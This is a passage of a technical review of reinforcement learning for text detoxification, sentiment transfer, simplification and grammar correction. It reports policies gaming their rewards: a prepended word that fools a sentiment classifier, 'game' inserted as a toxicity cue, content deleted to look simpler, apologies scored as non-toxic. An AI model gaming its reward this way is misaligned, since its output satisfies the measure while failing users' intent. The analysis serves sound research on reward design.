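2. They ran GRPO on all the toxic sentences in the training set, without the human rewrites. The policy wrote four candidates per sentence, and the reward was five times the probability of being non-toxic plus the similarity.

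The reward had no fluency term. The reference for the KL penalty was the model from the end of the first stage, which had already learned to edit lightly. In the 2024 experiment, the reference was a prompted model that rewrote rather freely.

The table gives results on 671 test sentences. "Ordinary training" means supervised training on all the human pairs, and the ParaDetox system is an older, smaller model trained on the same pairs.

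| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Acceptable grammar | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| ParaDetox system | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary training | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama 3.1, two stages with GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary training | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| Qwen 2.5, two stages with GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |
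| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |

The two-stage method made Llama's output non-toxic about ten percentage points more often than ordinary training did, while similarity fell by less than one point. For Qwen, both scores rose. Similarity was measured with sentence embeddings, which barely change when a "not" is missing, so the results can't rule out small reversals of meaning, though they do rule out the wholesale replacement of content that happened in 2024.

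Fluency moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. The 2024 policies produced smoother text as they moved away from the originals. The 2025 policies stayed close to the originals, and fewer of their sentences passed the grammar check than after ordinary training. Yu and colleagues see a trade-off between naturalness and preserving meaning. The lower pass rate may also be a good sign if it comes from keeping the originals' rough grammar.

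### What the supervised start contributed

Yu and colleagues also removed the stages one at a time. The averages for similarity and grammar leave out refusals, and a refusal counts as a failure in the other two columns.

| Llama 3.1 | Refusals | Non-toxic | Similarity | Acceptable grammar | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 278 of 671 | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 |
| GRPO without supervised start | 99 of 671 | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 |
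| Unfiltered supervised start, then GRPO | not reported | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 |

GRPO on its own raised similarity by almost 18 points. Llama 3.1 tends to restructure a sentence completely when it detoxifies it, and a reward with a similarity term kept its rewrites closer to the original. Reinforcement learning on civility and similarity can therefore reduce drift as well as cause it. The 2024 model with w = 0.4 also stayed closer to the original, but so close that it left the offence in place.

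Refusals explain more than half of the remaining gap between Llama without a supervised start and the model with one. Without the supervised start, Llama refused to rewrite 99 sentences, and 91.6% of the rewrites it did produce were non-toxic. Counting only the sentences it rewrote would raise J from 52.7 to about 61.9. That estimate is probably slightly too high, because the refused sentences may have been harder.

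The reward made refusals hard to unlearn. The evaluation counted refusals as failures, but a toxicity classifier rates a polite apology as non-toxic. For example, if non-toxicity is weighted by five, an apology that scores 1.0 for non-toxicity and 0.1 for similarity would get a reward of 5.1, while a close rewrite that scores 0.8 and 0.9 would get only 4.9. If all four candidates are apologies, GRPO can only reinforce one apology over another. A short period of supervised training gets the policy past this point, because proper rewrites then appear in nearly every group.

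Supervised training before reinforcement learning may protect meaning even when the reward has no similarity term. In *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on human detoxification pairs and then ran PPO. They describe the reward in their introduction as based on similarity and toxicity, but their formula contains only a toxicity classifier's score and a KL penalty. They report that similarity was higher after PPO than after supervised training alone, in both English and Russian.

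The opposite happened in 2024 at w = 1, when the reward also consisted of a style score and a KL penalty. One possible reason is the supervised start. Another is that a single toxic sentence often needs only one word changed, while an inappropriate argument may have a fault in every line. Najafi and colleagues do not try PPO without the supervised start, so we can't tell from their result how much each explanation matters.

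*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses the same order of training, applying PPO after supervised training, but for a different reason. It argues that supervised training teaches a model the features of a style but does not make it apply subtle ones consistently.

### Weights, settings and noise

Changing the weights affected similarity much less for Yu and colleagues than it had in 2024. When they raised the weight on non-toxicity from 1 to 5, the share of non-toxic rewrites rose from 92.85% to 95.98% and similarity fell from 84.54 to 82.39. In 2024, changing the ratio of the two weights from 0.67 to 1 had changed similarity by 34 points on a 100-point scale.

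One reason could be that the two goals conflict less in this task. Another could be that GRPO compares the four candidates for each sentence with one another. After the supervised start, all four will often be clearly non-toxic. Their non-toxicity scores then cancel out, whatever their weight, and similarity decides which candidate becomes more likely. The weight matters only in groups where some candidates are still toxic, and a high weight is appropriate in those groups.

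Raising the weight further to 7 lowered the share of non-toxic rewrites to 95.23%, a drop of five sentences out of 671. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifier in the reward is more lenient than the one in the evaluation, so extra weight on it can't remove the toxicity it misses. That could well be true in general, but such a small drop is weak evidence for it.

Other differences between settings also look like noise. The filter on the supervised pairs is the clearest case:

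| Minimum similarity of supervised pairs | Pairs left | J after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 2,186 | 67.61 |
| 0.4 | 2,094 | 64.53 |
| 0.5 | 2,011 | 69.61 |
| 0.6 | 1,869 | 67.05 |

J fell by three points when the worst 92 pairs were removed, although removing them should help if poor pairs do harm. It then rose by five when the next 83 were removed. Yu and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.4 to the noisy pairs that remain, but keeping even more of those pairs gave a better score. Ordinary variation between training runs would explain the whole pattern, and they give only one result per setting.

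Besides the final Llama system, the paper reports nine variants with a different weight, filter or amount of supervised data. Only one of the nine has a higher J than the older ParaDetox system. The final setting has the highest J in every comparison, and its scores there match the main test results exactly. If the researchers chose the settings by these results, the headline figure of 69.61 is somewhat inflated. GRPO made rewrites less toxic with little loss of similarity in every variant, so that finding is much more certain than the ranking of the best systems.

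### Results on other sentences

Yu and colleagues claim that their method, called GEM in the published version, generalises better than supervised training. To test this, they ran the trained models on two other datasets without retraining them. One is the data behind DetoxLLM, which contains web addresses, user names and emojis, and the other is a public detoxification set from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each table cell gives the percentage of non-toxic rewrites, then the similarity.

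| System | DetoxLLM data | Hugging Face data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary training | 64.49 / 78.46 | 86.40 / 83.88 |
| Llama 3.1, two stages with GRPO | 71.02 / 83.29 | 89.00 / 85.43 |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary training | 64.49 / 76.45 | 83.20 / 86.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, two stages with GRPO | 73.89 / 79.57 | 91.20 / 84.09 |

Both scores rose in three of the four comparisons, so the policy did more than trade one for the other. This is better evidence for GRPO than the small lead on ParaDetox. On the noisier data, more than a quarter of the rewrites were still toxic while similarity stayed around 80, so the typical failure was leaving an offence in place. A policy trained this way seems to edit unfamiliar text too little, whereas the 2024 policies edited too freely.

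### DetoxLLM: fluent and off target without a reward

DetoxLLM has the lowest similarity in the main table, and it was trained without reinforcement learning. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *DetoxLLM*, collected toxic posts from several platforms and had ChatGPT write non-toxic versions. They kept a pair only if all six of their toxicity classifiers rated the new version non-toxic. They did not use a similarity score to select pairs, so the filter favoured non-toxic rewrites whether or not they were faithful. They then trained Llama 2 on the pairs they kept.

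Khondaker and colleagues deliberately accepted some loss of meaning because they wanted a system that could also handle posts with no civil equivalent. They left such posts in the training data, paired with non-toxic versions that do not preserve the meaning. A second model compares the original with the rewrite and warns the user when their meanings differ. On human-labelled examples, this detector was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best existing paraphrase detector.

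They also trained the same base model on the human pairs from ParaDetox, which is close to a controlled test of the training data. On the ParaDetox test sentences, the version trained on human pairs scored 86.29 for similarity, compared with 60.72 for a version trained on ChatGPT's pairs. The share of non-toxic rewrites was almost the same, at 92.51% for the human pairs and 93.89% for ChatGPT's. Changing the training data alone therefore moved similarity by about 25 points. That is comparable to the loss of similarity in the 2024 experiment, although the similarity measures differ.

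Khondaker and colleagues report a J of 78.17 for the version trained on human pairs, well above the GRPO model's 69.61 on the same test set. They multiplied the three averages instead of averaging the products for each sentence, but the GRPO model would still only reach about 69.9 by that method. Both groups got nearly the same scores for the older ParaDetox system, so the metrics seem comparable. The grammar score behind the 78.17 is strange, though. At 97.92, it is about ten points above that of the human rewrites the model learned to imitate, and nobody appears to have explained why. If it is right, plain supervised training can beat the two-stage method on this test set.

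On posts from other platforms, the choice of training data involved a trade-off between preserving similarity and removing toxicity. The version trained on human pairs had a similarity of 84.52 but made only 73.16% of posts non-toxic, while DetoxLLM made 95.94% non-toxic with a similarity of 58.05. Khondaker and colleagues had four fluent English speakers rate rewrites of 200 posts. The raters judged 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites both non-toxic and faithful, compared with 40.6% for the older ParaDetox system. ParaDetox often left the toxicity in, which would count against it however much of the meaning it kept. But the raters were also satisfied with many rewrites that had modest similarity scores.

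In the same experiment, the chat version of Llama 2 often apologized for not being able to help. Its outputs were non-toxic 97.94% of the time and grammatical 99.07% of the time, and their similarity score was 20.48.

### Detoxification research in 2026

Later work has not settled on reinforcement learning as the best approach. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on pairs, as the state of the art. The paper's own method looks up toxic words in a list and names them in the prompt.

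With GPT-4.1-mini, a longer prompt that included a list of words raised average similarity across 15 languages from 0.74 to 0.85 and lowered the style score from 0.82 to 0.74. Changing the prompt thus produced the same kind of trade-off between the two scores as changing the reward weights. With the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, both scores rose, similarity from 0.56 to 0.72 and style from 0.59 to 0.75. The shorter prompt contained only an instruction to detoxify the sentence, while the longer one also included a request to keep the meaning and style close to the original. Some of the gain in similarity may therefore come from that request rather than from the list of words.

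Supervised training on artificial pairs also does well. *RT-SFT* (2026) makes its pairs by translating texts into another language and back, which removes much of their style. Llama 3.1 trained on such pairs had a style accuracy of 91.2% to 93.5% on ParaDetox, close to the GRPO results, though the evaluations differ too much for a direct comparison. In the same experiment, a Llama model given only five examples in its prompt had the highest BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the human rewrites, because it edited too little. Its style accuracy was just 79.2%.

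Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse text without a separate reward, is common in work on a neighbouring problem: stopping a language model from producing toxic text of its own. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses the best-known version, direct preference optimisation. For a prompt x with a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the model minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

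where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. In this case the preferred text is a cleaned-up sentence and the rejected text is the toxic sentence it replaced. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also trains on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, but aims to erase the internal features that distinguish them.

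Neither method rewrites an author's text, so neither has to preserve an author's meaning. A rewriter trained on the same kind of pairs could learn to change the meaning. The toxic original would always be the rejected text, so the model would learn not to copy it, but the loss doesn't measure whether the preferred text means the same thing. As with DetoxLLM, the result would depend on how faithful the rewrites in the training pairs were.

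## Do other style-editing tasks show the same failures?

Similar failures have appeared when researchers used reinforcement learning to change a text's sentiment or formality, or to simplify it. Most of the policies that rewrote inappropriate arguments changed too much, but the best-documented sentiment systems changed too little, altering a single word and copying the rest.

### Fooling a sentiment classifier with one word

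Sentiment transfer turns a negative review into a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping its subject. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, trained GPT-2 to do this with restaurant reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon. They rewarded the model based on a sentiment classifier's score and the similarity between sentence vectors of the original and the rewrite. Their full system also rewarded fluency, measured by perplexity, and naturalness, scored by a network that learned to tell rewrites from real reviews.

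Without the fluency and naturalness rewards, the Yelp policy learned to put a strongly positive or negative word at the front of the sentence and change little or nothing else. The classifier accepted 95.2% of its rewrites. When Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every rewrite, the acceptance rate fell to 58.4%. Yet the policy also had lower perplexity and more overlap with human rewrites than the model before reward training, so it scored better on all three automatic measures.

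Adding a word and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged works especially well when the similarity score counts shared word sequences. One reviewer wrote "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". A version of the system rewarded with BLEU put "great" in front of the sentence, which leaves all the original word sequences intact. The full system changed "first stop" to "best stop", which breaks several of them. The sentence with "great" in front also got a higher sentence-vector score, 95.2 to 81.9.

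This is the opposite of drifting too far, but in both cases the policy learns whatever satisfies the classifier while lowering the other scores least. One word can change a sentiment classifier's output, so the policy copies everything else. For an inappropriate argument, calm, general prose is the easier way to a high score. Giving similarity more weight discourages drift, but no choice of weights for style and similarity would discourage copying, because a copied sentence with "great" in front already scores near the top for both.

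The naturalness reward mostly solved the problem on Yelp. With it, deleting the first word lowered the classifier's acceptance rate only from 94.2% to 88.2%. Liu and colleagues found that perplexity alone was not sensitive enough, probably because it averages over all the words, so one odd word has little effect.

On the Amazon reviews, the policy exploited a flaw in the training data. The word "game" appeared 7,548 times in the negative training reviews and 58 times in the positive ones, so a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of a bad review. The policy then replaced other nouns with "game", which appeared 291 times in the rewrites of 500 positive reviews. In a review about making beef bolognese, "in the oven" became "in the game".

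Liu and colleagues tested the rewrites with a second classifier, based on a different kind of network, but this did not reveal the trick. The second classifier rated 70.4% of this policy's rewrites as having the right sentiment, compared with 57.6% for their full system and 51.3% for human rewrites. This is probably because both classifiers were trained on the same lopsided reviews.

Retraining the classifier alongside the policy reduced uses of "game" from 291 to 26, but the human writers had used the word only once. The full system also put "phone", a word found mostly in positive reviews, into rewrites of negative reviews 45 times, compared with 6 times for the human writers. Two earlier systems by other researchers had used "game" 55 and 69 times, so the flaw had probably already inflated published results. The system that used it 69 times scored 79.9% on the classifier, compared with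 62.2% for Liu and colleagues' system, but human raters scored it slightly lower for style, at 1.98 out of 3 compared with 2.09.

### Formality and single-word edits

In formality transfer, style and content rewards can conflict. Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, trained a small network on pairs of informal and formal sentences. They then added a style reward from a classifier, a content reward based on BLEU overlap with the human rewrite, or both.

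| Training | Overlap with human rewrite | Classified as formal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs only | 0.263 | 77.4% |
| Style reward added | 0.240 | 80.1% |
| Content reward added | 0.272 | 74.9% |
| Both added together | 0.259 | 77.2% |
| Content first, then style | 0.227 | 81.7% |
| Style first, then content | 0.286 | 72.3% |

When Sancheti and colleagues trained a model to make informal text formal, the style and content rewards each raised their own score and lowered the other. Using both together left the scores almost unchanged, and when the rewards were used in turn, the later one had the greater effect. The same classifier supplied the style reward and the final percentages, so the gains in formality may be overstated. The conflict isn't inevitable, because training on style and then on content raised both scores slightly when the model rewrote formal text as informal.

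Wu, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, tried to limit unnecessary changes by editing one word at a time. Their system chose a position in the sentence, then inserted, replaced or deleted a word there, or made no change. When they let the system learn which operation to use, it soon chose replacement almost every time. Their explanation was that replacing one loaded word is often the best way to change a review's sentiment. They instead chose operations at random during training to give the system practice with all of them.

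Wu and colleagues also had to stop the system from replacing different words with the same general one. If "delicious" and "caring" both become "bad", the rewrites are negative but no longer show whether the reviewer was writing about the food or the staff. The researchers therefore rewarded replacements from which another part of the system could recover the original word, which favours "bland" for "delicious" and "unconcerned" for "caring".

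Newer work on style imitation starts from larger language models and often uses GRPO. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a reward weighted 0.6 for resemblance to an author's style, 0.3 for content and 0.1 for completeness. A story gets the completeness reward only if it ends with "THE END". The task has no original text to preserve, so success at it is weak evidence of whether a rewriter trained in the same way would keep an author's meaning.

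### Simplification and the temptation to delete

Text simplification makes a text easier to read while keeping its content. There is a constant incentive to delete the difficult parts, because what remains usually counts as simpler. Researchers have combined simplicity, relevance and fluency scores in a weighted sum since at least *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

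*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward with several safeguards to train a model to simplify news paragraphs. The reward multiplies scores for simplicity, fluency and salience. To score salience, a separate model reads the simplified paragraph and then tries to fill in the original's content words, which have all been blanked out. The more words it fills in correctly, the higher the score. The reward drops to zero if the new paragraph is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, or contains a name that the original does not.

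The simplicity score has a target instead of rising without limit. Laban and colleagues rated every word from 0 to 8 by how common it is, on a logarithmic scale. If Δ is the average rating of the added words minus that of the removed words, then

vocabulary score = max(0, 1 − |Δ − 0.4| / 0.4)

The score is highest when Δ is 0.4, the median in human simplifications, so the policy gains nothing by going further. The target can also penalise a good edit. If the only word change in a paragraph were replacing "vigorous" (rated 3.54) with "strong" (rated 5.23), Δ would be 1.69 and the score would be zero.

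Laban and colleagues also trained versions with one component removed. Without salience, the policy omitted that NASA's Curiosity rover had spent 3,000 days on Mars and credited its photograph to "the team". Without fluency, it wrote fragments with scattered full stops, because short sentences count as easy to read. They expected the policy to exploit a fixed fluency score too, for example by changing capitalisation, so they added a network that kept learning to recognise the policy's output, much as Liu and colleagues had done.

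The safeguards prevented these gross failures, but the full system still lost content. The model filling in the blanks got 64.0% right from the system's paragraphs and 75.4% from human simplifications. The system's paragraphs were on average 85% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the human ones. All of the system's paragraphs had a better grade level on the readability formula used in the reward. On Lexile, a readability measure not used in the reward, 72% improved, compared with 79% of the human versions.

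One of its rewrites concerns library summer camps during the 2020 pandemic. "The global coronavirus pandemic" became "the crisis", and a sentence about bringing camp into children's homes became "They brought camp in". The edits are shorter and simpler, but the reader can't tell which crisis is meant or where camp was brought.

Laban and colleagues also had people read news texts and answer questions about them until they got every answer right. Readers of the system's versions took 142.6 seconds on average, 18% less than the 174.0 seconds for the originals, and needed about as many attempts. Much of the saving may have come from the system's versions being shorter. If reading time is proportional to length, a text 87% as long as the original should take 151 seconds, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the difference. That probably overstates the effect of length, since length and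 time were only weakly related in the study. The experimenters chose questions that could be answered from both the originals and the human simplifications, so the results show that some important facts survived but don't rule out the loss of others.

### Simplification with newer models

Larger models write much better sentences than GPT-2 but can still learn to exploit a crude simplicity score. Li, Arase and Crespi (2025), in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, used PPO to train Phi-3-mini, a model with about three billion parameters, to simplify sentences for learners of English. Their initial reward gave one point for each word from the learner's target vocabulary and 1.5 for each phrase. After a few training steps, the model was repeating a few common words that earned points.

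They fixed this by paying less for words that had become too frequent in the model's output. If a word or phrase makes up a share p of all the matches, and the vocabulary list has m entries, then

reward per match = 1 if p < 1/m, otherwise exp(−αp)

where α sets how quickly the reward falls. Anything above the learner's level gets −1. A second model also scored whether the whole sentence was at the right level. With these rewards, the models used a wider range of target words.

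The reward did not measure whether the rewritten text kept its meaning. To preserve meaning, Li, Arase and Crespi relied on the original model's ability to paraphrase and on a penalty for moving away from that model. On a standard set of sentences, a language-model judge gave the untrained model 0.807 for keeping the meaning. The intermediate and advanced versions scored higher, at 0.952 and 0.872, but the beginner version scored lower, at 0.708.

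In one example, a place is too far for Jamie to walk to, especially as she is pregnant and tires easily. The beginner version is "Jamie is too tired to walk far because she is pregnant", which drops the destination and gives tiredness as the only reason. Human raters judged that 76% to 83% of the trained models' sentences kept the meaning, compared with 89% of the reference sentences. They did not rate the untrained model's sentences, so their judgments can't show whether training helped.

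In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) found a flaw in their reward before training on it. The reward was SARI, which compares the words that a rewrite adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human simplification. Their model sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit. These overlong outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text happened to contain some of the words in the human simplification.

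They therefore multiplied the reward by a length penalty whenever a rewrite was more than five words longer than the human one:

penalty = exp(−4 × extra words / length of the human rewrite)

If the human rewrite has 20 words, an output with five extra words isn't penalized, but one with six loses 70% of its reward. During GRPO training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%. SARI on a separate Catalan test set rose from 43.31 to 44.50 after training on English examples, but didn't improve significantly after training on Catalan or Spanish translations of the same examples. The penalty clearly fixed the overlong output. The evidence for better simplification is weaker because there was only one run per language, SARI also supplied the reward, and no humans rated the outputs.

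Other recent systems built safeguards into the reward from the start. *Right at My Level* (2026) rewards a high share of words at or below the learner's level, which a model could achieve by deleting every hard word. The reward therefore also checks that the text is coherent and preserves the meaning, using a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. *RLDE* (2026), a system for editing documents, identifies deletion as a way to exploit a readability reward. It penalizes a new paragraph that is too short or whose similarity to the old one falls below a threshold.

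Question answering gives some idea of how a readability reward affects content. After training with a variant of GRPO, the models in *RephQA* (2025) answered public-health questions at a grade level 41.4% lower on average, but their answers often became less accurate. Because the models were writing answers rather than editing a text, they had no original wording to keep.

Some researchers now train models on comparisons between finished rewrites instead of directly on a reward. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write up to seven simplifications of each text and used a complexity score to pick a better and a worse one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. They did not consider meaning when picking the pairs, but human raters still gave the model high marks for keeping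 the content, especially at the two higher of the three target levels.

A likely reason is that all the candidates came from a model instructed to preserve the content. The lowest level remained the hardest. For most of the training sets, Mustakova and Sorokin always picked the simplest candidate at that level, which would favour deletion if deleting content lowers the complexity score. The best model hit the target level 87.15% of the time, as measured by the same scorer used to select the training pairs. A human annotator judged that 75% of a sample of 60 matched the target level in grammar.

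### Grammar correction as a contrast

Grammar correction usually has a small set of right answers, so a reward can check a correction instead of estimating its quality. Language models tend to over-edit here too. In *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe models rephrasing sentences for fluency when only the grammar needs fixing. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Chinese model in the ordinary way and then with GRPO, rewarding it mainly for matching an accepted correction or leaving a correct sentence unchanged.

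In the table, precision is the percentage of the model's edits that were right, and recall is the percentage of the needed edits that it made.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 without further training | 18.8 | 36.1 |
| Trained to write the correction directly | 64.8 | 36.8 |
| Trained to reason before correcting | 58.0 | 46.2 |
| Trained to reason, then GRPO | 60.7 | 47.0 |

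GRPO improved precision and recall for the model that reasons first. The gains were much larger on sentences from a different source, where precision rose from 47.9 to 62.0 and recall from 41.7 to 47.9. This reward therefore reduced unnecessary editing, although the model that wrote corrections directly still had the highest precision.

The reward may explain part of that remaining gap. The model earned 0.1 for changing a faulty sentence without fixing it, and −0.05 for leaving it alone. When every attempt at a hard sentence fails, GRPO therefore makes the attempts that changed something more likely, however small the difference in reward.

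A short review in *VAA-CSEC* (2026) says that GRPO has replaced PPO and direct preference optimisation as the dominant method, and that reinforcement learning has reduced overcorrection. *CSRP* (2026) rewards corrections to Chinese text by how much they improve it per edit. Such rewards are harder to design for tone, because there is no list of accepted answers.

### A run that collapsed on 20-character summaries

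A small personal experiment shows how a reward that measures only length can fail in another way. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, one person trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. This is a shortening task, not style transfer. The reward was

R = −|20 − number of characters|

so a perfect length earned 0, whatever the summary said. Less than 1% of the way through the data, the model began filling every answer with random numbers up to the maximum length.

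This is better described as a training collapse than as reward hacking, the write-up's term, because the reward did not favour the behaviour. A 256-character answer earns −236, while a sensible 60-character summary earns −40. Once every answer to a post had the same length, all the advantages were zero and the reward could no longer correct the model. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. The write-up covers a single run, so it can't show how often this happens or which setting caused it.

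### Results across tasks

The table covers the cases with the clearest measurements.

| Task | Scores rewarded | What improved | What got worse or stayed poor | Who measured it, and how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, Yelp | Sentiment, similarity | Classifier acceptance, to 95.2% | Most of the change was one added word | Liu and colleagues, by deleting the first word |
| Sentiment, Amazon | Sentiment, similarity, fluency, naturalness | Classifier acceptance, to 83.2% | Nouns replaced with "game" | Liu and colleagues, by counting words |
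| Formality | Style or overlap with human rewrites | The score rewarded last | The other score | Sancheti and colleagues, with the reward's own classifier and BLEU |
| News simplification | Simplicity, fluency, salience, length and name checks | Reading time, down 18% | Less content kept than in human versions | Laban and colleagues, with readers and a fill-in-the-blank model |
| English for learners | Target vocabulary, sentence level | Use of target words | Meaning at beginner level | Li, Arase and Crespi, with word counts and a language-model judge |
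| Catalan simplification | SARI, with copying and length penalties | Overlong output almost disappeared | No significant gain on the separate test with translated training data | Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues, with SARI and length |
| Chinese grammar | Match with accepted corrections | Precision and recall, compared with the model before GRPO | Precision still below direct correction | Li, Yin and colleagues, against human corrections |

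## Does scoring each edit keep the whole text on target?

When a reward scores only the finished rewrite, an invented sentence gets the same credit as the faithful sentences around it. In 2026, Ziegenbein and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the policy propose separate edits and testing each one, which also let an author accept some edits and reject others. The method worked fairly well on individual edits, but an argument can still lose its point through a series of edits that each pass every test.

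### From single edits to a reward

The policy is Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Its prompt contains the argument, split into sentences, and an instruction to fix the inappropriate parts "while preserving the author's core point". The policy returns a list of edits, each with the words to replace, the replacement and a reason, such as toxic emotions. The training program then computes the reward:

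1. It applies each edit on its own to the sentence it belongs to, and tests the result for similarity, fluency and pattern conformity. An edit that passes all three tests counts as human-like.
2. It calculates the share of proposed edits that passed.
3. It applies all the passing edits together, and a classifier scores the new argument for appropriateness. If no edit passed, this score is zero.
4. It averages the two numbers.

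As a formula,

R = 0.5 · appropriateness after the passing edits + 0.5 · (passing edits / proposed edits)

Suppose the policy proposes four edits, three pass, and the argument with those three applied scores 0.6 for appropriateness. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. Without the failing edit, it would be 0.80. A failing edit can't raise the reward by making the argument more civil, because the program scores appropriateness without applying it. This method applies the threshold approach to each edit instead of to the whole text.

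The reward does not penalize extra edits. If the policy in this example also fixed two lower-case letters, five of its six edits would pass and the reward would rise to about 0.717.

Training made two passes over the same inappropriate arguments as the 2024 work, with eight sets of edits per argument. It used the Dr. GRPO variant of GRPO and the same very weak KL coefficient as in 2024. Ziegenbein and colleagues set the weight between the two parts of the reward at 0.5 without tuning it. They say the weight mostly affects how fast the policy learns, but they report no runs with another value. I wouldn't take their claim on trust, because a small change of weight made a large difference in 2024.

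### What the similarity test lets through

The similarity test uses EmbeddingGemma, a sentence-embedding model from Google, to compare the original sentence with the edited one. An edit passes if the similarity is above 0.6757. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe this threshold as the 99th percentile of similarity scores for human edits, and say that passing edits are comparable to or better than 99% of human edits.

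The threshold is almost certainly the 1st percentile of human edit scores, not the 99th. Since 99% of human edits score above it, the test rejects only edits that stray further from the original than nearly all human edits do. At the 99th percentile, only 1% of human edits would pass. Most human edits change a few words and should score close to 1, so that threshold would be too strict for 82.3% of the untrained model's edits to have passed.

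In Google's *Generate Embeddings with Sentence Transformers*, two sentences that describe a chef cooking dinner for guests in different words have a similarity score of 0.80. "She is an expert in machine learning" and "He has a deep interest in artificial intelligence" score 0.45, or 0.64 with Google's prompt for similarity tasks. The score of 0.64 is just below the threshold, even though the sentences describe different people with different levels of knowledge. An edited sentence usually keeps most of its words, so it starts from a much higher score. In tests by Anschütz and colleagues with another embedding model, adding or removing a negation lowered similarity by 0.14 on average. A drop of that size from near 1 would still leave an edit well above the threshold.

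The human edits come from IteraTeR. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) introduced this collection of revisions to Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and news reports. Some of the revisions deliberately add or update information. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022) describes discarding nearly 40% of the collection to remove such edits. If the threshold calculation included these edits, they would have lowered the threshold.

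The fluency test is better suited to its job because its before-and-after classifier was trained partly on the kind of text it has to classify. The training data included 9,519 edits from the GRPO training, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled. When the classifier accepts an edit, it is right 88% of the time.

### How the pattern conformity model works

Pattern conformity concerns the form of an edit. A program labels each word or word piece with one of five operations: keep (outside the edited stretch), keep-in-edit (unchanged but inside it), delete, add or substitute. Changing "Marriage and the government should not mix" to "Marriage and the government should remain separate" gives five keeps and two substitutions.

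A tiny language model with 486,406 parameters learned to predict the next operation from the ones before it, using the IteraTeR edits.

The program then calculates the perplexity of an edit's operations as it does for words. An edit passes if this perplexity is below the 99th percentile for human edits, so the test correctly rejects edits with unusually high perplexity.

The test should catch edits that change scattered words across a long stretch of text, which Ziegenbein and colleagues consider typical of language models. People more often group changes that depend on each other into one block. But the conformity model's input doesn't include the words themselves. Deleting "not" from "The city should not close the library" gives three keeps, a deletion and three keeps, and so does deleting "really" from "The city should really close the library".

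Because perplexity is an average, an odd edit is also harder to detect in a long sentence. Suppose an edit consists of five operations with a probability of 0.05 each, and each unchanged word has a probability of 0.98. With five unchanged words, the perplexity is 4.5, and with thirty, it is 1.6.

Few edits failed. The untrained model passed 93.1% of the time, and the four PPO models from 2024 passed between 87.8% and 93.1%. "Human-like" here refers only to how people revise encyclopedia articles and abstracts, which is a different task from toning down an angry comment.

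### Closer edits, but a more distant text

The table compares policies trained from the same Llama model with different rewards. Every trained policy's reward included appropriateness, and the first column lists the edit tests it also included. The next three columns give the percentage of edits that passed. The last three describe the argument after all the proposed edits are applied, including those that failed.

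| Edit tests in the reward | Similarity | Fluency | All three | BERTScore | Perplexity | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 82.3 | 65.9 | 54.3 | 0.707 | 48.7 | 40.4% |
| None | 66.2 | 48.9 | 31.6 | 0.326 | 20.0 | 89.8% |
| Similarity only | 95.1 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 0.376 | 27.0 | 77.3% |
| Fluency only | 61.0 | 87.2 | 39.2 | 0.465 | 22.7 | 78.7% |
| Conformity only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 28.1 | 0.292 | 31.2 | 90.2% |
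| All but similarity | 70.0 | 77.4 | 51.1 | 0.545 | 30.6 | 66.7% |
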